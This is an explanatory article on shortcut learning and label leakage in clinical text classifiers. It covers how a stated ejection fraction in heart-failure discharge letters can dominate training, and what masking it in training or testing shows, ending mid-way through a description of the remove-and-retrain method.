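# Shortcut learning from stated measurements in clinical notes, and what masking them does

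## Ejection fraction, discharge letters and text classifiers

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a medical document to one of a few categories, such as one of two types of the same disease. Researchers usually build one by training a language model on thousands of documents whose category they already know. Often the documents contain the answer. A letter about a heart patient may describe symptoms, drugs and test results from which a cardiologist could work out the type of heart failure, but also state the ejection fraction, as in "LVEF 25%", which is enough to identify the type. A model trained on such letters may learn little more than to find that number, and then do badly on letters that lack it. This is called shortcut learning. One remedy is masking, which means deleting the number or replacing it with a neutral placeholder before the text goes into the model. A comparison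 on Dutch discharge letters in Amsterdam found almost no difference between masking the number and leaving it in, partly because of how long the letters are and how much text the models can take.

### Heart failure and its classes

Heart failure is a set of signs and symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, that appear when the heart does not work properly. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) estimates that 1–3% of adults have it and that fewer than 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis.

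Doctors divide these patients by left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the percentage of blood that the heart's left chamber pumps out with each beat. If EDV is the volume of the chamber when it is full and ESV the volume left after it contracts, then

LVEF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV.

If the left ventricle holds 160 ml when full and 120 ml after a beat, it has ejected 40 ml, so the LVEF is 25%. The volumes usually come from echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart. *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction in Heart Failure* (Freire and Vaz da Silva, 2026) describes the recommended technique, the biplane method of disks. The examiner traces the inner wall of the chamber in two flat images, and software estimates the volume as a stack of thin disks, assuming the chamber is roughly an ellipsoid. Repeated readings commonly differ by 5% to 8%, and in one European registry, rounding to a multiple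 of five affected about 37% of patients. The heart itself also changes over time. In a 15-year follow-up cited in the paper, 44% of the patients who began with a reduced ejection fraction later moved to another class.

For some years heart failure had three classes: reduced (HFrEF), mildly reduced (HFmrEF) and preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF). In June 2026 an international task force issued the Second Universal Definition of Heart Failure, in which Walsh, Køber and colleagues (2026) dropped rigid cut-offs and the middle class, but kept a group from the first definition, of 2021, for patients whose ejection fraction has improved. Biegus and Ponikowski (2026) summarise the argument in *The second universal definition of heart failure (2026). What’s new?*: measurements vary, different imaging methods give different values, and a value in the forties is unlikely to reflect a healthy heart,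 since the lower limit of normal is about 52% or 53%. In August the European Society of Cardiology kept a numerical cut-off but also dropped the middle class, because its patients resemble those with HFrEF and benefit from similar treatment. However, the Heart Failure Society of America had insisted as recently as May that HFmrEF is a distinct condition, as Kohli (2026) reported in *Practical Guidance for Managing HF with Mildly Reduced Ejection Fraction*.

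| Scheme | HFrEF | HFmrEF | HFpEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guideline, 2021 | 40% or less | 41–49% | 50% or more |
| Second Universal Definition, June 2026 | no fixed cut-off | no such class | no fixed cut-off |
| European guideline, August 2026 | below 50% | no such class | 50% or more |

The change matters for anyone who reuses an older classifier. The 2025 Amsterdam study distinguished HFrEF (below 40%) from HFpEF and excluded the patients in between. A patient with an ejection fraction of 45% was in neither class but now has HFrEF under the European guideline. The European registry study *Outcomes of heart failure with reduced, mildly reduced, or preserved ejection fraction* classified 58% of its 10,162 patients as HFrEF, 17% as HFmrEF and 25% as HFpEF, so the new rule would move about one patient in six into HFrEF and bring that group to roughly three quarters of the total.

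### What a discharge letter contains

When a patient leaves hospital, the doctor in charge writes a discharge letter to the colleagues who will take over the care. *Interpretable phenotyping of Heart Failure patients with Dutch discharge letters* (Torri, Boonstra and colleagues, 2025) quotes fragments that show roughly what these letters contain. They open with a date, a reference and a patient number, then give the reason for admission, the medical history, the patient's own account, the physical examination, laboratory values, scan results, a conclusion and a list of medicines, and close with names.

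An LVEF value most naturally belongs with the echocardiography results, which tend to come some way into the letter. It can also appear in the history, as the result of a scan from years ago, or beside another test. For example, one of the Amsterdam fragments reports an ejection fraction of 73% from a scan of the heart's blood supply. Other letters give no number and only describe left ventricular function as good or poor.

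The class often has to be inferred from prose because the LVEF is missing from the fields of the record that a computer can query, was measured elsewhere, or awaits an echocardiogram. Diagnosis codes seldom help because doctors mostly enter the generic heart failure code instead of the codes for systolic and diastolic heart failure (older names that correspond to HFrEF and HFpEF). In Amsterdam, codes settled the class in 97 of 27,773 cases. Torri and colleagues suggest using an inferred class to help doctors when the echocardiogram is late or unavailable, and to help researchers assemble a group of patients with one type of heart failure. A simple search program would be enough if all the letters stated the LVEF.

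The following letter is invented, and much shorter than a real one:

> Mr V., aged 67, came to the emergency department after three weeks of worsening breathlessness and swollen legs. He had a large heart attack in 2016. Echocardiography showed a dilated left ventricle and poor left ventricular function, LVEF 25%. We gave intravenous furosemide and started sacubitril/valsartan and spironolactone. If his heart has not recovered after three months on these drugs, he will be a candidate for an implantable defibrillator.

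"LVEF 25%" is the stated value, a measurement that reveals the label. Everything else is the narrative, from which a cardiologist would have little trouble classifying Mr V without seeing the number. The narrative includes a verbal judgement, "poor left ventricular function", which is nearly as informative as the number, and several indirect clues. One is the old heart attack, since patients with HFrEF more often have heart failure caused by coronary artery disease, while those with HFpEF are on average older and more often have high blood pressure, diabetes or atrial fibrillation. Another is the plan for a defibrillator, since the Amsterdam guidelines for annotating letters list a three-month trial of medication before that decision as a sign of HFrEF.

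### From letters to a fine-tuned classifier

Training needs labelled letters. A gold label comes from an expert who has read the record. Gold labels are expensive, so most projects have a few hundred at best. For the rest they use silver labels, which a program assigns from diagnosis codes, measurements in the database or patterns in the text. A program that searches Mr V.'s letter for "LVEF" followed by a number would find 25 and assign HFrEF. Silver labels are cheap, but some are wrong, because the program may pick up a value from an earlier admission or a measurement that was off by a few points near the threshold.

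Most of the classifiers discussed here belong to the family of BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model from 2018. Its developers first trained it on a large body of general text to predict hidden words using the words on either side. (Hiding the words is also called masking, but it is unrelated to masking a stated value.) A second, much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the network to a particular task. Fine-tuning was the most common approach in Sakai and Lam's (2026) review, *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, where 35 of 65 studies used it.

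In fine-tuning, a tokenizer first cuts each letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "breathlessness" might become "breath", "less" and "ness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens. A small extra layer combines these lists into a single number p, the estimated probability that the letter belongs to the HFrEF class. The training program then compares p with the letter's label and calculates a penalty. For an HFrEF letter, the usual penalty is −ln p, which is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of letters.

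The penalty depends only on the answer. A model that predicts 0.9 from the old heart attack and the defibrillator gets the same penalty, 0.11, as one that predicts 0.9 from the stated "25%". *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about clinical prediction in general: minimising average error does not separate clues about the patient's state from judgements that clinicians have already made.

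BERT and many of its descendants accept at most 512 tokens, which is roughly a page of plain English. Dutch medical prose reaches this limit sooner because a compound like *linkerventrikelfunctie* (left ventricular function) tends to break into several tokens. Two simple ways to handle a long discharge letter that exceeds the limit are truncation and chunking. Truncation keeps only the first 512 tokens. Chunking splits the letter into pieces of 512 tokens, runs the model on each and combines the outputs. For instance, if the letter's score is the highest probability among its pieces, a letter whose pieces have probabilities of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.40 would score 0.85.

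Truncation matters for the study of masking. If the echocardiography results begin at token 700 and the letter is cut off before that point, the model's input doesn't include the LVEF, so masking the value changes nothing.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a model scores ten letters. The four HFrEF letters get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six HFpEF letters get 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model labels five letters HFrEF, three of them correctly.

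- **Precision** is the share of the positive calls that are right: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of the true positives that the model finds: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here, and the HFrEF letter has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

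Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.58 removes one false alarm, which lifts precision to 0.75 and leaves recall unchanged. AUC needs no threshold and is less easily inflated by an imbalanced set of patients. If 80 of 100 letters are HFrEF, a useless model that labels every letter HFrEF has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, but an AUC of 0.5. High precision with a mediocre AUC is therefore a reason to check the class balance.

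### Shortcuts and leakage

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the first general statement of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouping under one name failures that researchers had described separately. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network can solve the task using either shape or position. Both rules also work on new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test cannot tell them apart. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between object and position, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

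They also describe a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

Fine-tuned text models behave in much the same way. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added the word "honestly" to short texts that BERT had to sort into four emotions. They put it in every text that expressed excitement, about two thirds of the joyful ones, a third of the amused ones and none of the neutral ones. BERT was right 91% of the time on test texts with the same pattern. When the pattern was reversed, its accuracy was 20%, worse than random guessing.

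Unlike the planted word "honestly", which has no bearing on emotion, the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) defines the class, and a doctor who ignored it would be making a mistake. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the model is meant to classify letters that lack the number, then a rule that needs the number is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers wanted and fails when the value is absent or wrong.

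Label leakage is different from shortcut learning, although the two often appear together. It occurs when the input contains information that would be unavailable in real use. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same admission, and reached an AUC of about 0.97. But hospitals finalise those codes only after discharge, so no doctor could have had the prediction in time to use it. The most predictive codes included those for brain death and palliative care.

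Yang and colleagues distinguish the two faults by when the information exists. If a worried doctor has already ordered a blood test, the order is legitimately in the record, so a model that relies on it has no leakage, but it may still be of little use for warning the doctor. They cite an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. Its AUC was 0.62 over all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 once the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

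Some papers use the term "label leakage" more broadly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which law applies to a court case, uses it for case descriptions that mention the statute outright, and masks every number to deal with the problem. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, extends the term to labels that a rule computes from the model's own inputs. This would include any silver label that a program extracted from the letter itself. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates a problem of timing from a problem of what the model has learned.

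Mr V.'s letter can illustrate both shortcuts and leakage. A researcher who runs a classifier over finished letters to assemble a study group may legitimately use the words "LVEF 25%", and if the model depends on them, that is a shortcut. If the hospital wants the prediction on the evening Mr V. arrives, before his heart ultrasound, the same words in the training letters are leakage.

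## How a stated value becomes a shortcut

### When a program reads the label from the letter

A hospital with 20,000 unlabelled letters can use a program that searches for stated LVEF values to give many of them silver labels in an afternoon. After the program labels Mr V.'s letter HFrEF, the letter goes into the training set with its text unchanged, so the classifier's input includes "LVEF 25%", the same words the program used to label it.

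In such a training set, a few characters of each letter determine its label, so a network that learns the program's rule can bring its penalty close to zero. The narrative alone leaves the label uncertain. Suppose the history, symptoms and drugs in a group of letters justify a probability of 0.85 for HFrEF, and 85 in 100 of those letters carry that label. A network that uses only the narrative will then have an average penalty of at least −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 = 0.42 per letter, however long it trains. Using the number removes nearly all of that penalty, so training favours the number as soon as the network can pick it out.

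Training pushes the model most strongly to rely on the stated number when the program has mislabelled a letter. Suppose a letter mentions "LVEF 55%" from a 2012 scan, then describes a heart that has since become dilated and contracts poorly. The program picks up the old value and assigns HFpEF. A model that weighs the narrative sensibly might give HFpEF a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 2.3, whereas a model that copies the program gets almost no penalty. Every mistake of this kind therefore trains the network to rely on the number over the other evidence. A test set labelled by the same program will not reveal the problem, because a model that copies the program's rule will match its labels there too, including the wrong ones.

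### When the label comes from elsewhere

The hospital could instead take its labels from the echocardiography database. The stated value and the label would then both come from the scan, but neither would define the other. When a doctor rounds a value, mistypes it or copies an old one into the letter, a model that relies on that number is penalized, and the narrative can help it predict the label.

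This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the stated value agrees with the database in 97 letters out of 100, a model that uses only the value has an average penalty of about 0.13, still far below the 0.42 for the narrative. It helps more in testing, because letters with an outdated or mistaken value now count against a model that relies on the stated value. Some of the Amsterdam labels came from the text of the letters, so both situations matter there.

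A stated answer can predict a label well even when the label comes from an official source. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a legal benchmark, takes its labels from court registries, but the documents often contain the name of the category. A scan that only searched for those names was right for 96.5% of the Dutch cases in one task and 83.9% of the French cases in another. With the names masked, the same scan dropped to 51.2% and 33.2%, no better than always choosing the most common category. As the paper points out, the scan proves only that the answer is available, not that a model uses it. But masking the names also greatly reduced the accuracy of most of the nine language models in the benchmark, although none of them had been trained on the task.

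### Predicting a phrase after removing it

A label taken from the text can still be useful if the phrase it came from is removed from the input. Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016), in *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework*, built classifiers this way without any gold labels for training. A physician chooses an anchor, which is a phrase, code or drug that hardly ever appears in a record unless the patient has the condition. For example, "from nursing home" is an anchor for living in a nursing home. The program deletes the anchor from the records and trains a classifier to predict which records contained it. The classifier's score then serves as an estimate of whether the patient has the condition.

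The justification is a short argument by Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They were working with protein databases, which list the proteins that belong to a category and never the ones that do not. For heart failure letters, let y = 1 if the patient has HFrEF, let s = 1 if the letter contains the phrase (say, an LVEF below 40), and let x be the rest of the letter. The argument needs two assumptions:

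- **Exclusivity:** the phrase occurs only in true cases, so P(s=1 | y=0, x) = 0.
- **Independence:** among true cases, the chance that the phrase appears does not depend on the rest of the letter, so P(s=1 | y=1, x) is a constant, c.

Write q for P(y=1 | x), the probability of HFrEF given the rest of the letter. Splitting the probability of the phrase by the true class gives

P(s=1 | x) = q · P(s=1 | y=1, x) + (1 − q) · P(s=1 | y=0, x)

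= q · c + (1 − q) · 0

= c · q.

The chance that the letter contained the phrase is therefore the chance of HFrEF multiplied by a constant.

Suppose 60% of HFrEF letters state a low value, so c = 0.6. A letter whose narrative makes HFrEF 90% likely should score 0.54, and one whose narrative makes it 20% likely should score 0.12. The scores are too low as probabilities of HFrEF, but their order is right, and AUC measures only order. The usual threshold of 0.5 has to be lowered to 0.30.

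To turn the scores back into probabilities, Elkan and Noto estimate c as the average score of held-out examples that had the phrase. In an artificial test with a true c of 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 such examples. The estimate tends to be too low if the remaining text leaves some doubt about those examples. A developer who only wants a ranking doesn't need to estimate c.

If the phrase stays in x, the independence assumption fails, because P(s=1 | y=1, x) is 1 for letters with the phrase and 0 for letters without it, instead of the constant c. The phrase determines s, so the classifier gives a score of 1 to every letter with the phrase and 0 to every other letter, regardless of the narrative.

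Such a classifier can have a respectable AUC even though it has learned nothing about heart failure. If we draw one HFrEF letter and one HFpEF letter at random, again with c = 0.6, the HFrEF letter has the phrase and scores higher in 60% of draws. In the other 40%, both letters score 0, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Among letters that lack the phrase, which are the ones a hospital needs a classifier for, the AUC is 0.5.

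### Anchors in an emergency department

Halpern and colleagues tried the method on 273,174 visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One emergency physician chose the anchors for 42 conditions, spending about ten minutes on each. The researchers trained simple logistic regression classifiers on 200,000 visits. For eight conditions, they checked the results against gold labels, which were answers the treating physicians gave at the end of the visit. The AUCs ranged from 0.90 for a suppressed immune system to 0.97 for pneumonia and septic shock. Where there were enough gold labels for a comparison, the method beat classifiers trained on 5,000 of them for every condition except living in a nursing home. These figures somewhat overstate how well the narrative alone predicts each condition, because in use the method puts the anchor back and gives any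 record that contains it the top score.

When the anchor is a piece of text, the program also removes the three words on each side of it. These words often depend on the anchor because of how people write, whatever the patient's illness, and this breaks the independence assumption. In Mr V.'s letter, the program would remove "left ventricular function" before "LVEF 25%" and "We gave intravenous" after it. If doctors habitually write "left ventricular function" just before the number, a classifier could use those words to predict that a number had been there. It would then give too low a score to a true HFrEF letter whose author used different wording. The window is narrow enough to leave "dilated left ventricle" in Mr V.'s letter, and even the word "poor".

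Halpern's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Electronic Phenotyping in Support of Precision Medicine* (2016), suggests inspecting the words with the largest weights and checking whether they often appear next to the anchor. If they do, removing a window of words around the anchor can reduce the problem. Some features are tied to the anchor for other reasons. For example, a drug's name in the notes is tied to its dispensing record, and the developer can remove the name or make it an anchor as well.

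A classifier can still rely on obvious clues after its anchor is removed. The diabetes classifier's anchors were a diagnosis code and a class of drugs, and it gave the most weight to the abbreviation "DM" in the doctors' comments. Agarwal, Podchiyska and colleagues (2016) saw something similar at Stanford in *Learning statistical models of phenotypes using noisy labeled training data*. They labelled records by keywords and left those keywords out of the features, but their type 2 diabetes model still gave the most weight to "diabetes mellitus", more than twice the weight of the drug metformin. Even so, the model's precision was 0.90 on 304 records that clinicians had reviewed, compared with 0.81 for the keyword search that had labelled its training data. For heart attacks, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80.

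The exclusivity assumption held only loosely in Boston. According to Halpern's thesis, the precision of the anchors was 0.86 for pneumonia but 0.22 for a suppressed immune system, partly because the physicians who supplied the gold labels sometimes missed a case. The method can survive this. If a share e of the patients without the condition also have the phrase, regardless of what else their records contain, the derivation gives

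P(s=1 | x) = e + (c − e) · P(y=1 | x),

which still rises with the probability of the condition as long as c is larger than e. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016), in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, accordingly give up exclusivity for a related method and keep independence, though they assume that the error rates are known.

Independence is therefore the main concern, and it is doubtful for ejection fraction. Suppose cardiology wards state the value in 90% of their HFrEF letters and geriatric wards in 30%. If the rest of the letter reveals the ward, a classifier that has learned to predict whether the value is stated will give a cardiology letter three times the score of a geriatric letter with equally strong evidence of HFrEF. Bekker and Davis (2018) call the assumption of a constant c very strong and propose a weaker one in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under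 the Selected At Random Assumption*.

### Keyword errors and random errors

When a keyword rule produces silver labels, its mistakes have causes that are visible in the text, so a larger training set may not average them out. Agarwal and colleagues appeal to a theorem that if a share τ of the labels is wrong, roughly m / (1 − 2τ)² noisy examples are as good as m clean ones. At an error rate of 15%, that means about twice as many examples, which are easy to produce when a program does the labelling. But the theorem assumes that labels flip at random, so it doesn't cover the keyword rule's mistakes.

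Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, tested how much this difference matters. They labelled news articles, newsgroup posts and film reviews by seed words, a short list of keywords for each class. One post complained about pointless options on cars, including power windows. It was labelled "computers" because it contained the word "windows", though its true category was sports. Another post, about a circuit judge and an abortion protest, was labelled "science" because it contained the word "circuit".

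A common remedy for bad labels is to train a classifier on all of them, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and discard the rest. This works only if confidence indicates which labels are correct. Dong and colleagues therefore made a second version of the data in which they chose the wrongly labelled documents at random. They kept the same documents and the same error rates overall, within each class, and between each pair of classes. BERT's confidence was a good guide to the correct labels in this version but a poor one with the keyword errors, because there BERT had learned to assign high confidence to any document that contained a seed word.

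The explanation is the same as for the old LVEF value in the heart failure letter. Nothing in a document predicts a random label error, so a network can fit the error only by memorising that document. But when a car post is mislabelled because it mentions windows, the word that caused the error is in the text, and a network that learns "windows means computers" fits both the right labels and the wrong ones.

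Dong and colleagues then deleted the seed words from the training documents, trained BERT again and used its new confidence scores to select half of the labels. The table gives their reported macro-F1 for the final classifiers (F1 averaged over the classes, in per cent), averaged over five runs. "Random deletion" removes words whether or not they are seed words, and the last column is an ideal case in which they used the true labels to discard every wrong label.

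| Dataset | Wrong labels | All labels | Confident half, seed words kept | Confident half, seed words deleted | Confident half, random deletion | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 16.3% | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 classes | 12.5% | 80.1 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 classes | 11.5% | 78.4 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 classes | 25.7% | 69.0 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
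| New York Times, 26 classes | 31.8% | 68.7 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 92.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 28.4% | 71.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

Selecting by confidence mostly didn't help while the seed words were in place, and on the New York Times articles with 26 classes it scored ten points lower than using all the labels. Deleting the seed words raised F1 on five of the six datasets. On the 26-class articles, it recovered about 21 of the 33 points between selection by confidence and the ideal case. The exception was the film reviews, where the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Those reviews are also short, with a median of 26 words, so deleting the seed word leaves less to learn from.

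Random deletion needs no list of keywords. If the program deletes each word with probability p, a document contains n_s seed words and n_c other words that point to its true class, then the chance that all the seed words disappear and at least one useful word survives is

r = p^(n_s) · (1 − p^(n_c)).

The first factor is the chance of losing every seed word, and the second is the chance of not losing every useful one. The value of p that maximises r is

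p* = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c).

The five-class newsgroup data is estimated to have one seed word and 140 useful words, which gives a p* of 0.965 and an r of 0.96. The best policy is therefore to delete more than 96% of the text, leaving about ten words of a typical post. In experiments with different values of p, the best results also came at around 0.9 or above. Milder deletion does little when a document repeats the giveaway. If a discharge letter states the ejection fraction three times, deleting half its words at random removes all three mentions only one time in eight.

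Much of the benefit of deleting most of a text comes from removing the seed words. Deletion also helps a little by giving the network more varied examples, which are harder to memorise. Dong and colleagues tested this on both versions of the newsgroup data. Deleting words at random but always keeping the seed words gave significantly worse results than ordinary random deletion, although the documents differed by only a word or two. Removing the seed words first and then deleting other words at random gave only slightly better results than ordinary random deletion.

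This is the clearest evidence that a labelling rule can create a shortcut and that deleting the rule's keywords can weaken it. But it comes from classifying text by topic and film reviews by sentiment, where a seed word is often a poor guide to the class. An ejection fraction is a far better guide, so there will be fewer wrong labels to correct. The main problem in heart failure letters is likely to be the one derived above, that a model given the stated value can fit the labels without learning from the narrative.

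### Labels from language models

Many projects now use a large language model to label each document, then train a smaller classifier on those labels. There is no keyword list, but the label still comes from the input text. If a letter contains "LVEF 25%", a language model choosing between HFrEF and HFpEF will very probably go by the number, and training a BERT model on those labels rewards it for using the number just as before.

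Deletion is harder here because nobody has written down which words decided the label. Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried random deletion with X-Class, which labels documents by their overall similarity to the class names. They saw no significant improvement, and they suspect this is because no particular seed word had produced the labels.

It is less clear whether language models make systematic mistakes, as a keyword rule does. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared several models and prompts with human annotators on YouTube replies. The models agreed more with one another than with the humans, except on an easy fifth of the replies, which is what we would expect if the models shared the same errors.

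Running the same model again would not reveal such errors. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether the medical student in each artificially generated practice consultation had carried out the required steps. Repeated runs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.9. But telling GPT-4o to "strictly evaluate" the student tended to lower the number of criteria it marked as passed.

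*OmitEHR* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Two internal medicine clinicians labelled 300 sentences from hospital notes by whether a summary should include them, without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels. They disagreed with each other on 57 sentences. On 48 of those, one clinician agreed with the model, and an adjudicator sided with the model 31 times. The paper concludes that most of the remaining disagreements were borderline cases rather than systematic errors. That is plausible for a judgement as loose as what belongs in a summary, but it provides little evidence about a task where one number determines the answer.

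The effects on the smaller classifier are better documented. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports lower performance, unstable predictions and early plateaus in learning, with the worst results on complex tasks and rare classes. Filtering the labels and combining several models only partly helped. The paper also suggests using a numerical representation of the text to predict where the language model will make errors, which could work only if those errors depend on the text.

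*Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025) found that small models were moderately worse at finding diseases when they learned from a language model's labels (F1 of 0.84) than when they learned from human labels (0.89). The language model itself reached 0.82. Such labels are therefore usable but imperfect, though these results do not separate the harm of random errors from that of a learned shortcut.

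A modest number of gold labels may help more than a more sophisticated method of producing silver ones. Zhu et al. (2023) found that adding clean labels to the training data mostly eliminated the advantage of sophisticated weak-labelling methods, even with only five clean examples per class. Gold labels leave the stated value in the input, though, so a model trained on them can still learn to look it up.

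When a language model labels the letters, the developer can have it quote its evidence, as GPT-4o did for the French consultations, and delete the quoted passage before training. However, the quoted passage may not be what determined the label, and the same fact may appear elsewhere in the letter. The developer can instead mask the ejection fraction before the language model sees the letter. The model then has to judge from the narrative rather than the number, but the developer gives up the most accurate evidence for the label.

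## Masking in training, at testing, in both or in neither

A developer can mask the ejection fraction in the training letters, the test letters, both or neither. Masking it in the training letters changes what the model learns, while masking it in the test letters changes what the score measures without changing the model.

| Arrangement | What the model can learn | What the test score measures | What the score cannot tell you |
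|---|---|---|---|
| Never masked | To use the value, the narrative or both | Accuracy on letters as doctors write them | Whether the model would cope without the value |
| Test-only masking | The same | Accuracy of that same model once the value is gone | Whether a drop comes from the missing value or from the unfamiliar text |
| Training-only masking | To use the narrative | Accuracy on ordinary letters for a model that never trained on the value | Whether the number, when it reappears, helps the model or confuses it |
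| Always masked | To use the narrative | How well the narrative predicts the label | How far a model trained on unmasked letters relies on the value |

For their main results in Amsterdam, Torri and colleagues masked the value in training, because some of their silver labels came from the letters, but not at testing, because real letters can contain it. Chang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning enhanced acute heart failure phenotype prediction using natural language processing*, withheld the LVEF from the model in both training and testing. They predicted a patient's class of heart failure during the admission from notes and structured data.

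### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 60% of a hospital's letters state the ejection fraction, and that reading the value gives the right class 98% of the time. The developer trains a lookup model on the letters as written, and it learns to find the value. When a letter states no value, this model is right only 65% of the time. The developer also trains a narrative model on masked letters, and it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the letter states a value.

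On ordinary letters, the lookup model's accuracy is

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 65% = 84.8%.

If the developer masks every value in the test letters, it falls to 65%. The four arrangements then give four scores:

| | Test letters as written | Test letters masked |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup model (trained on letters as written) | 84.8% | 65% |
| Narrative model (trained on masked letters) | about 80% | 80% |

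The lookup model has the higher overall score, but it scores 15 points lower on letters that lack the value. Its lead also depends on how often doctors state the value. If a share s of letters state it, the lookup model scores 65 + 33s per cent overall, which is more than 80 only when s is above 0.45. At a hospital where 30% of letters state the value, it would score 74.9% and lose its overall lead.

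The lookup model's 65% is plausible if a program took the labels from the stated values, because learning from the narrative would then barely reduce the training loss. If the labels came from elsewhere and many of the training letters had no stated value, the loss on those letters would stay high until the network also learned from the narrative, and the gap between 65% and 80% would shrink.

The narrative model's score on ordinary letters is "about" 80% because nobody can be sure how it will handle a number it never trained on. It may ignore the number or get some use out of it, since a language model's pre-training text includes many percentages and perhaps some ejection fractions. Dong and colleagues saw a small benefit of this kind. They trained a classifier on documents with the seed words deleted, and it did slightly better on the original documents than on ones without those words.

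Masking the test letters lowers the score by 19.8 points if the developer keeps the lookup model, but by only 4.8 if the developer replaces it with the narrative model. The larger drop measures how much the lookup model depends on the value, and the smaller drop measures how much the value adds to what a model could have learned from the narrative. The lookup model relied almost entirely on the value, but a reader who saw only the 84.8% and the 80% might conclude that it hardly used the value.

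### Why a drop under test-only masking is ambiguous

In the example, we know why the lookup model loses 19.8 points, because we made it up. In a real experiment, the same drop could have a different cause. Imagine a model that ignores the ejection fraction and is right on 84.8% of ordinary letters from the narrative alone. It has never seen the placeholder that now stands in 60% of the letters, and on those it does little better than guessing, at 52%. Its overall score under test-only masking is

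0.60 × 52% + 0.40 × 84.8% = 65%,

the same as the lookup model's.

Letters that never stated a value can distinguish the lookup model from the model confused by the placeholder, because they need no editing. The lookup model would score 65% on them, and the confused model would score 84.8%. The comparison is imperfect, since letters without a value may come from other wards or describe patients who are harder to classify.

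Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs and replaced a random 90% of the input with a constant colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, which reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the loss had little to do with missing information.

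Text models have the same weakness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in the usual way and then masked every token of the test texts. Only the length of each text remained, and RoBERTa did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common class. It had been trained with the mask token in pre-training, where such models typically have 12% or 15% of their tokens masked, but it had probably lost what it had learned about the token during fine-tuning.

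Both experiments are extreme. Masking an ejection fraction changes only a few tokens in a letter of several hundred, so the effect of unfamiliar text is probably much smaller. The effect also depends on how the developer masks the value. If the program deletes "LVEF 25%", the result closely resembles a letter that never gave a value, and the training data may include many such letters. If it keeps "LVEF" but replaces the number with a new symbol, the unfamiliar text appears exactly where the model has learned to rely on a number.

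### Removing the value and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They developed it to judge importance measures, which are methods that claim to show which parts of an input a network relied on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the importance measure to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, say 30%, with a constant colour in both sets.
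3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and score it on the altered test images. Repeat this five times, because training runs differ.
4. Compare the result with that of networks trained after the removal of the same share of pixels at random.

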